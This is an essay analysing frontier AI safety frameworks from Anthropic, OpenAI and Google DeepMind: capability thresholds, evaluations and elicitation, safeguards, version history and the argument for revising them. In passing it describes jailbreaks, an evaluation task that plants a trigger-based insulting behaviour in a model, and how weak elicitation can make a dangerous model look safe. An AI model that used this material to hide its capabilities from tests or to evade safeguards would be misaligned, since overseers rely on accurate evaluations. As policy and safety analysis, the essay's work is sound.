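# The case for treating frontier AI safety frameworks as living documents

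## Frontier safety frameworks and the argument for revising them

A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will identify and manage the severe risks those models could pose. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Some writers still use an older name, "scaling policy", for all of them. The frameworks set a high threshold for severe risks, and other policies cover problems such as biased or mistaken answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, covers only risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of many people.

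The companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily. California and the European Union have since passed laws on the subject, but Anthropic and OpenAI deal with legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" for that purpose and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice. So most of the promises in a framework are still voluntary, and the company can revise them.

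### What a framework contains

Frontier safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels in each area of risk, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. All of these describe what a model can do, rather than harm anyone has done with it, so that companies can act before the harm occurs. It therefore matters a great deal how well a threshold is calibrated, meaning how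 closely the point at which it triggers matches the point at which the risk appears. A company that sets a threshold too low will restrict harmless models, while setting it too high means the safeguards come late.

Developers run evaluations to assess a model's dangerous capabilities. Many measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's success at a task. In one test sketched in OpenAI's beta framework, biology students try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent. Some use only a search engine, while others also use the model, and the difference in success between the groups is the uplift. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so OpenAI planned to test versions specially trained for the misuse in question, without protections.

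Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. They include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limits on access, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic groups its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. Google DeepMind also reviews a "safety case" before launching a model that has reached a relevant level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe a safety case as a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level.

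Company executives make the final decisions. At OpenAI, the leadership decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation; under the 2023 beta, the board could reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside experts may test models or comment on the reasoning, but neither company gives them a veto.

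### One commitment from test to consequence

An if-then commitment joins these parts by requiring the developer to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if they are not. OpenAI's 2023 rule on hacking illustrates this well because the company published a worked example.

Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. It scored each model twice, once without protections and once with them. A model without protections counted as critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects without human help, or could devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI would release a model only if its score with protections was medium or below, and would keep developing it only if that score was high or below.

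In the worked example, the team that runs the tests discovers a much better way of prompting models. Using it, the team projects that cybersecurity risk will reach critical within six months, once a new model finishes training, and asks for a fast-track decision. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI must then halt training of that model until protections can keep the risk score at high or below, and tighten security against everyone who would now want to steal the model. The team continues monthly tests with and without the protections. Before development resumes, a third party audits the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

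People have to use judgement at nearly every step of this, such as how hard to push the model in the test, whether the forecast is any good and whether the protections suffice. But they decided in advance that training stops if the protected score would be critical.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. This result falls in the grey zone, where a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Although OpenAI called the finding preliminary, it paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*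 (2026).

A confirmed Critical rating is not a ban either. In November 2026 OpenAI gave that rating to another model, GPT-6 Cyber, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI had already listed limiting release to trusted parties as a potentially effective protection. At the Critical threshold, the developer must meet stricter conditions before going ahead, and it judges for itself whether it has met them.

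Deciding whether a threshold has been met is sometimes harder than deciding what to do once it has. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, quotes a filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the published safety assessment of its newest model, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But this would surprise a reader who expected a threshold to be triggered by capabilities observed in a model.

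### Versions, and the power to change them

All three companies have revised their frameworks. Anthropic keeps a dated list of its framework's versions online. The table gives the main versions at each company up to December 2026.

| Date | Developer | Version |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, first version |
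| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, second version |
| March 31 and May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 and 2.2 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, third version |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 |
| April 2, April 29 and May 26, 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 |
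| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 |

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was again revising its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023.

Developers said early on that they would revise their frameworks as knowledge grew, which is what they mean by calling them living documents. OpenAI introduced the 2023 beta of its framework as "a living document describing OpenAI's processes" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and called its own estimates of the risk levels "speculative". It used the phrase again in a 2025 update before the Paris AI summit and when it released version 2 that April. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic wrote, "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document." It expected to learn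 more about capabilities and risks, refine its safety measures, and gain experience of a field in which risk depends on what many developers do. That last reason for revision is unrelated to better tests. Google DeepMind similarly wrote that its framework "will continue evolving".

A safety framework described as a "living document" could be revised to be stricter or looser. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi, an early reader of OpenAI's beta, was very happy that it was open to revision, but he was hoping for a stricter text and complained that the Critical thresholds seemed too high.

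The companies reserve broad powers to make these changes. Under OpenAI's beta framework, a team that wanted a change would submit new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group would assess the proposal and the leadership would decide, though the board could reverse the decision. The leadership could also decide without the advisory group. In version 2, OpenAI added a power to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise.

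At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text and log the differences, but it may do so on the day the text takes effect. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps this procedure. A party to a contract needs the other party's consent to get out of it, but Anthropic can change its commitments alone as long as it does so publicly, which is why the reasons for a change matter so much.

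### The argument in five premises

Defenders of revision argue that revising the frameworks is allowed, and that leaving the early commitments unchanged can make AI development less safe. The argument has five premises, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

1. The people who drafted the first frameworks could not know which tests, thresholds and safeguards would work. The policy texts bear on this directly, because drafters often recorded their own doubts.
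2. Some of the commitments proved miscalibrated or unworkable. Developers' reports on working under them are relevant here, though the developers have an interest in the answer. Capability measurements that later researchers can set against the original thresholds are a useful check.
3. People ignore such commitments, raise false alarms because of them, or avoid the tests that would trigger them. Direct evidence from inside AI companies is scarce, so the case rests largely on models and experiments about warnings, and on field studies of industrial safety rules. Those studies describe routine violation, which means breaking a rule so regularly that the breach has become the normal way of working.
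4. Leaving the commitments in place therefore costs safety. To test this, one has to look at what they achieved as well as what they spoiled. A flawed commitment can still serve as a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise postpone.
5. Revision fixes the problem better than enforcement would. Legal theory helps, in particular the work on rules, which fix in advance what must be done, and standards, which state an aim and leave its application to later judgement. So does the record of what developers did when they revised.

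The "therefore" in the fourth premise depends on substantial unstated assumptions. A company might ignore half of a badly written commitment but build better security because of the other half, which may still improve safety. The fifth premise is a comparison, and someone could accept the first four and still reject it, for instance by arguing that a company that ignores an awkward rule needs an outside enforcer more than a new rule. Opponents can also accept the first premise but argue that if nobody knew what would work, the sensible response was to promise more caution.

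Evidence that a threshold is miscalibrated can also be hard to interpret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the relevant threshold. These findings could mean that the threshold was set too low, or that it was well placed, since METR calls it an early warning threshold and an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Deciding between the two requires a view of how much lead time the safeguards need.

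### A modest claim and a strong one

"Frameworks should be revised" can mean two different things. The modest claim is that developers should adjust their tests and thresholds as knowledge grows, but still be required to wait if the necessary safeguards are missing. The strong claim is that they should drop binding conditions altogether and rely on public goals, published reasoning and their own judgement. The difference is whether any finding would still oblige the developer to delay after the revision. If OpenAI replaced its definition of Critical hacking ability with a better one, whether stricter or looser, it would be acting on the modest claim. If it replaced the duty to halt training with a duty to publish a report, it would be acting on the strong one.

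In RSP 3.0, Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments", and says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused the company of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. The accusation is largely fair, but some binding conditions survive. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It also promises to delay where necessary to match competitors' safety measures, if all competitors at the frontier can make a strong case that they have contained the risk.

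Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for the rewrite. The first was that it could not specify future tests and safeguards in detail, and had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". The second was that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. This competitive reason would hold even if the drafters had known in 2023 exactly which tests would work. It may be a good reason, but it is separate from the living-document argument, and evidence for that argument's five premises does not support it.

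Those premises, if true, are nearly enough to support the modest claim, since a badly placed threshold is a reason to move the threshold. The strong claim also requires the premise that no binding condition could be written well enough to be worth keeping, or that binding conditions are themselves harmful. The most likely argument for it is that binding conditions lead companies to avoid tests. If a company avoids a test because a bad result would halt a valuable project, a more accurate threshold may not help much, because the company would still fear the halt.

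## What the first policies specified and what they left open

The first three frameworks describe many of the gaps in their drafters' knowledge of tests, thresholds and safeguards. They also contain some promises without any such warning, and a lack of knowledge is a weaker justification for changing those.

The items below from the first policies fall into three groups. An item is settled if the company gave definite content and treated it as binding, a placeholder if the company offered content only as an aim, an illustration or a first attempt, and blank if the company gave no content. A settled number can still be a guess, because "settled" describes only how firmly the company stated it.

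### How often to test, and how early a test should trigger

All three companies tied their testing to "effective compute", which counts both the amount of calculation used to train a model and improvements in training methods. Anthropic defined it as roughly the amount of calculation a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. If a company doubles its computing and finds a method that needs half as much calculation for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold. Nobody can measure this directly, so Anthropic planned to infer it from its models' capabilities, such as how well they predicted text outside their training data.

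Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also promised tests every three months, since a model can improve after its main training through fine-tuning (extra training for particular purposes) or better tools. Google DeepMind (2024) was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI would test whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough, and otherwise as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change. It set no calendar interval for tests, though its Preparedness team had to report monthly. Over a 64-fold increase in effective compute, these schedules require about six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, counting only those triggered by compute.

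A model tested at intervals can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early. It aimed for a "safety buffer" of 6x, so that a test would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear.

Suppose that models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the test should trigger at 100. Anthropic tests a model at 90 units and the test does not trigger. If the buffer is right, the company can conclude that a model with six times as much effective compute, 540 units, would still not be dangerous. The next test is due at 360 units, well below 540. That test triggers, and the company can stop well before 600. In the worst case, one test comes just below 100 units and does not trigger, and the next comes just below 400. Effective compute could then still grow by half before reaching 600, so training can continue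 while staff run the tests.

Google DeepMind's plan left less room for error. The company promised an "adequate safety buffer". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical forum post, puts that buffer at 6x or more. If tests came at sixfold intervals and the buffer were exactly sixfold, a test just below 100 units could raise no warning, and the next might not come until just below 600, at the edge of the danger. OpenAI stated no buffer and planned to forecast risks instead. Under its beta framework, a test that raised no warning was informative about the current model, but any judgment about the next model depended on the forecast.

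The example's weak point is its assumption that anyone knew where the danger was. No one had yet built a model at ASL-3, so no one could check whether the tests really triggered a sixth of the way there. For one kind of danger, Anthropic tried to create the buffer by setting the trigger at half of a list of tasks, which it called conservative. Converting that threshold into a factor of six in compute would require knowing how quickly models improve at the tasks and how quickly the danger itself grows. Anthropic could keep its promise about the testing interval just by running tests on time, but keeping the buffer also required information that nobody had.

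### Thresholds with and without numbers

Under Anthropic's policy, a model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also qualify if someone could bring it to either level with extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training, since anyone who stole the model might do that work.

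The misuse threshold is not quantitative. Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts which threats to consider and what to measure, and it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem.

Anthropic defined the autonomy threshold in numerical detail, using five tasks that were each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to add an administration page to Flask, a common tool for building websites. Another was to retrain an open-source language model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behave normally. The model being tested would get ten tries at each task, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and one success was enough to pass. It would reach the threshold by passing at least half the tasks, meaning at least three of the five.

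This threshold is fairly sensitive. If a model succeeds on one try in ten and the tries are independent, it has about a 65% chance of passing any one task and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five. But the threshold, though the most precise in the policy, was also one of the most provisional. Anthropic described the tasks as examples and placeholders for what it would use if it had to run a test that day. It expected them to "almost certainly change substantially" and still planned to check more carefully how long they take humans.

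OpenAI applied its four risk levels to weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy as well as hacking. A few definitions suggest numerical thresholds. For instance, a model could count as medium risk in hacking if it more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers at key tasks. But the sample scorecard that accompanied these levels has letters in place of test results, as in a test where cybersecurity professionals find "<X% more bugs" with the model's help. OpenAI had decided which abilities to worry about but had not said what test scores would show that a model had them.

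Google DeepMind started with seven Critical Capability Levels: one for autonomy and two each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The only figure in them comes from an example, a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading lab. Dragan, King and Dafoe reported in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that the company's researchers had already tried a set of tests on its best models, but in the framework itself the company left the tests and their pass marks for later.

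Anthropic barely defined the levels above ASL-3. It offered an "early guess" that an ASL-4 model might be able to survive and copy itself in the real world, or might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. It warned that its ideas about the higher levels would probably bear little resemblance to the final version, and it filled the ASL-5 row of its summary table with an ellipsis. Anthropic was free to change its guess about ASL-4, but it promised to define ASL-4 and its tests before first training an ASL-3 model, and to define ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model.

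### Safeguards, and what happened without them

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have security good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could not do so without significant expense. Its list of specific security measures was only a summary, based on a RAND report that had not yet been published. Before Anthropic released such a model, world-class experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from it, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, and fail. Anthropic also had to monitor for attempts at catastrophic misuse and ensure records were kept for at least 30 days.

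OpenAI mostly specified the result it wanted and left the means open. It listed measures that might lower a model's score far enough, such as refusals and removing dangerous material from the training data. For a model at the Critical level, it also required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, but it did not describe what that evidence would look like.

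Google DeepMind defined five grades of security and four grades of protection for released models, but it had not yet decided which thresholds called for which grades. The top security grade allowed almost no human access to the model's weights. The strictest grade for released models required high confidence that nobody could use the dangerous capability at all, and the company called the technical options for achieving this "an open research problem".

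The companies also differed in how firmly they promised to stop. If a test triggered before the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic would resume training only after writing a better test and updating the policy.

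In that last provision, Anthropic anticipated in 2023 that some alarms would be false, and it chose to wait while it fixed the test. The first version of the policy therefore already included almost exactly the modest claim for revision.

OpenAI was about as firm on the principle, setting score limits for release and further development. Google DeepMind was looser. If a model reached the warning point before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause work or "implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test. In May 2024, it was still only aiming to have the framework in place by early 2025.

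| Item | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Settled: every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | Settled: at more than 2x; no calendar interval | Placeholder: aim of every 6x and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Safety buffer | Settled as a target: 6x | Blank; forecasts instead | Placeholder: "adequate" |
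| Thresholds | Misuse settled in words only; autonomy a placeholder | Placeholder: "speculative" levels | Placeholder: seven initial levels |
| Test pass marks | Placeholder for autonomy, blank for misuse | Blank: "X%" | Blank |
| Safeguards | Settled in outline for ASL-3 | Required score settled; measures are examples | Grades described; link to thresholds blank |
| If safeguards are missing | Settled: pause | Settled: no release or no further development | Placeholder: hold, or add other protocols |
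| Higher levels | ASL-4 a placeholder, ASL-5 blank; deadlines settled | Placeholder: Critical | Blank; more levels expected |

### Expecting a first version to change

Anthropic modelled its policy on ideas that METR, then called ARC Evals, was developing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, presented company policies as practice for later rules and regulation. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong first version within months. The policies would then improve as outsiders criticised them and the companies learned how well they worked. METR also doubted that the tests were ready, and was not sure that anyone could build tests that caught early warning signs without "constantly sounding false alarms".

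Revision was therefore expected from the start, and was not an idea that defenders of living documents invented later to excuse a retreat. But METR said a good policy had to ensure that the company would not change it in a rushed or opaque way. It also said that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

METR also suggested an escape clause, because it worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, which might leave the world worse off. A developer could reserve the right to continue scaling if it believed that the risks from others' continued scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would still have to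 test for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic included a much narrower exception. It could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help with the defence. It would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards does not obviously qualify. Anthropic also said in a footnote that other companies' language models would not justify a lower safety level for its own, even if those models posed a catastrophic risk.

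*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post by the person who led the work on the new policy, says the policy had always included language "specifically flagging" that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a generous reading of version 1.0, because the emergency clause allowed loosening in response to someone else's actions only in a situation far more extreme than competitors declining to make the same promises. The post does accept that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

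### What critics wanted instead

Much of the early criticism concerned what the companies had left vague. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, October 2023) argued that the policies lacked the basic parts of ordinary risk management. In most dangerous industries, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then estimates the risks and reduces them until they are low enough. Anthropic's policy called some risks "unlikely" without saying how unlikely. The post called for experts and forecasters to estimate risks such as the annual chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model, and to publish the results.

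*Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance by the think tank IAPS, also asked for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. It tentatively suggested setting the ASL-3 threshold at a hundredth of the risk chosen for ASL-4. If a company set ASL-4 at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, ASL-3 would start at 1 in a million.

Unlike a test or a safeguard, the acceptable level of risk is something a company chooses, and it can decide that a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high without knowing how to measure that chance in a given model. Defenders of the companies could answer that nobody in 2023 could estimate such risks to within a factor of a hundred. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the policies left the acceptable level blank. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* also points to nuclear safety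 in the 1970s, when engineers began to put numbers on accidents they understood poorly and became more careful by doing so.

A vague threshold also lets a company loosen its policy without changing the text. If the policy rules out only models that "substantially" increase a risk, the company can become more relaxed about what counts as substantial. This is worse than an open revision, which gives people a new version to criticise.

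Other critics thought the policies required too little. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the beta, praised it at first, then withdrew most of the praise and hoped the finished version would have lower thresholds. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* judged none of the companies' policies close to adequate, though some were importantly better than others. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by someone who had helped refine the idea, was more favorable. It called Anthropic's policy "preliminary" but argued that it already reduced risk by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely if they were not ready in time.

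Of simeon_c's objections, the most relevant to living documents is that no one had shown a safety framework improving substantially within a few years, although the whole case for these policies depended on it. A company can rewrite its own policy faster than an industry can agree on a standard, and Anthropic published its second version after thirteen months, citing the lessons of the first year. But a quick revision can also make a policy worse, so speed alone doesn't answer the objection.

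### Which promises were firm

The claim that the drafters could not know what would work is strongest for the tests. A company that prints "X%" in place of a result, or calls its tasks placeholders, plainly tells readers to expect changes. This is better evidence than a general statement that the document is "living", which is easy to make and applies equally to every sentence in it. The claim also holds for ASL-4 and above, and for almost all of Google DeepMind's framework. It is weaker for the definitions of dangerous capability, because the companies had a fairly clear idea of what worried them, even though they were unsure exactly where to draw the line.

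Anthropic promised to pause if it could not meet its security and release conditions in time, and it knew that this might happen. It said that it expected the ASL-3 conditions to be "difficult, binding constraints", possibly within a year or two, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In the same document, it admitted that its tests were immature and that some of the later safeguards might need research breakthroughs.

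The two kinds of promise are connected, because a duty to pause is only as strict as the test that triggers it. A company could keep the duty word for word and still weaken it a great deal by choosing a more lenient threshold. But what the drafters didn't know about tests in 2023 doesn't justify removing the duty itself, because they were aware of those gaps when they made the promise. Anyone arguing for its removal would need to cite something the companies learned later, when they tried to work under these rules.

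## What developers reported after working under their first policies

Anthropic has published far more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind about what went wrong under its first policy. Its employees knew about problems outsiders could not see, such as rushed tests or colleagues who understood the same requirement differently. But they chose what to disclose, and most were explaining a revision they wanted people to accept. An admission that embarrasses the company or weakens its case for the revision is therefore better evidence than a general statement that it has learned a lot.

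### Four shortfalls in the first year

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it also published a short review of how well it had followed version 1.0. The company listed four shortfalls and judged that each posed minimal risk.

Anthropic finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said its teams used the extra time to improve their elicitation, which made the evaluations better. In version 2.0 of its policy, it clarified the ambiguous definition of the interval and extended it to six months so that teams would not have to rush. This was a big change for a small delay, which an extra week would have covered. Anthropic did not argue that improvements after training, its original reason for testing so often, had become less of a concern.

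Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. It believed the new tasks were a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 removed the ambiguity, and Anthropic said it would try to clarify such points earlier in future. Defenders of revision can fairly cite this as a case where the policy's wording hindered a better test, though only slightly, because Anthropic could have satisfied the stricter reading by publishing an update with the new tasks.

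Some of Anthropic's evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, where the tester asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, where the model makes several attempts and only the best one counts. Anthropic had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that they had led it to seriously underestimate its models. It responded by tracking such gaps systematically. The lapse doesn't suggest that the policy was badly written, because the techniques were already standard and a looser requirement would not have led anyone to use them.

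Anthropic had trouble with the 6x safety buffer in its first policy. In one unnamed risk area, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not make the confident predictions this required. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered this safe while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. It noted the situation in version 2.0 of the policy. This is the clearest case in the review of a promise the company did not know how to keep, and the most important, because the testing schedule depended on the buffer.

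Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of compliance. The buffer is a good argument for flexibility and the missing elicitation techniques for better tracking, while the late evaluations could support either. Since Anthropic reviewed itself, outsiders can't tell whether there were other shortfalls, or whether these four were as harmless as it thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund raise a similar objection to the company's newer reporting, which they describe as "grading its own homework".

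### What Anthropic had noticed by May 2024

Anthropic had described several of these difficulties five months before the review, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company said that parts of the policy were ambiguous and that very specific requirements were unlikely to last where the research questions were still open. Experts disagreed about which risks to prioritise, even in established fields such as chemical and biological weapons. Question-and-answer tests were quick to run but might not reflect real risks. Uplift trials were useful for measuring misuse but took a long time and needed enough participants to give a meaningful result.

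Anthropic had also found that elicitation has no natural stopping point. A tester can improve the prompts, give the model better tools, or train it further on the dangerous task. At some point the tester is creating an ability rather than uncovering one, and Anthropic could see no clear line between the two. So a company can never prove that it has elicited everything. This doesn't excuse the gaps Anthropic reported in October, though, because asking a model to reason step by step clearly uncovers an ability rather than creating one.

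Anthropic had tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk. It said that this helped prevent commercial pressure from loosening its standards, but that the resulting thresholds could be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". Opponents of revision also cite commercial pressure as a reason to keep crude thresholds. A company that replaces such a threshold with a broader judgement may assess the risk more accurately, but it loses some protection against its own incentives.

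Anthropic suggested a compromise on safeguards, in which a policy could set a goal, such as defending the model's weights against non-state attackers, without listing the controls in advance. Before relying on those controls, the company would have to write a detailed list of them, have disinterested experts review it, and get the board's approval. In the same post, Anthropic repeated its promise to pause training or deployment if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. After eight months under the policy, it was making a modest case for revision, asking for more freedom to choose its safeguards while still accepting the duty to pause.

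### Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite

By February 2026, Anthropic had changed its mind about that duty. When it announced version 3.0, it first listed what had gone well. The old policy had pushed it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had implemented the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. Other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and governments had begun to require developers to publish them.

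Anthropic's main disappointment was with the capability thresholds. It had hoped that when a model reached one, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it often could not tell whether a model had reached the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the level of biological risk unclear. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in which people did laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

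Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research. Earlier that month, it had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

When a result was ambiguous under the old policy, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The policy therefore still protected people from Anthropic's own models, and the ambiguity mainly left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to do the same. The policy failed at one of its aims, but that is a different problem from a threshold that triggers at the wrong point.

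Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because governments had acted slowly and were now more interested in competitiveness, and because the safeguards for its higher levels might be impossible to achieve without help from others. It could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone. It had hoped that by the time those safeguards were needed, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. That hope turned out to be too optimistic, and a better test or threshold would not have fixed the problem.

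### Ambitious targets and impossible ones

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote the longer personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He has a clear stake in the policy. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and started pushing for the rewrite a month later. But he also criticises decisions he had supported, and those parts are more credible than his praise for the new version.

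Williams and Freund read competition as Anthropic's main justification. Karnofsky says he was mainly trying to fix design flaws and already knew that the prospects for regulation were poor. He considers both his own account and the company's honest, but only his supports the case for treating frameworks as living documents.

The design flaw Karnofsky discusses most is that the policy set some targets nobody could reach. He thinks a safety policy is best at pushing a company to act when its targets are ambitious but achievable. His best example of such a target is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to block jailbreaks that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. This required work from many parts of the company. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to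 run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure partners offering the models ran the same filters.

Many of these people were busy with other things, and some had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes they cooperated because everyone knew that leadership had publicly committed to the goal. He doubts that the threat of a pause did much to motivate them. He thinks it was enough that missing the goal would be embarrassing and that anyone who endangered it would face questions. He is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

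Preparing for ASL-4 went very differently. The goals were "daunting and abstract", and the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work was gone. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or improve its security gradually and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He also felt strong pressure to find that models had not reached the relevant thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

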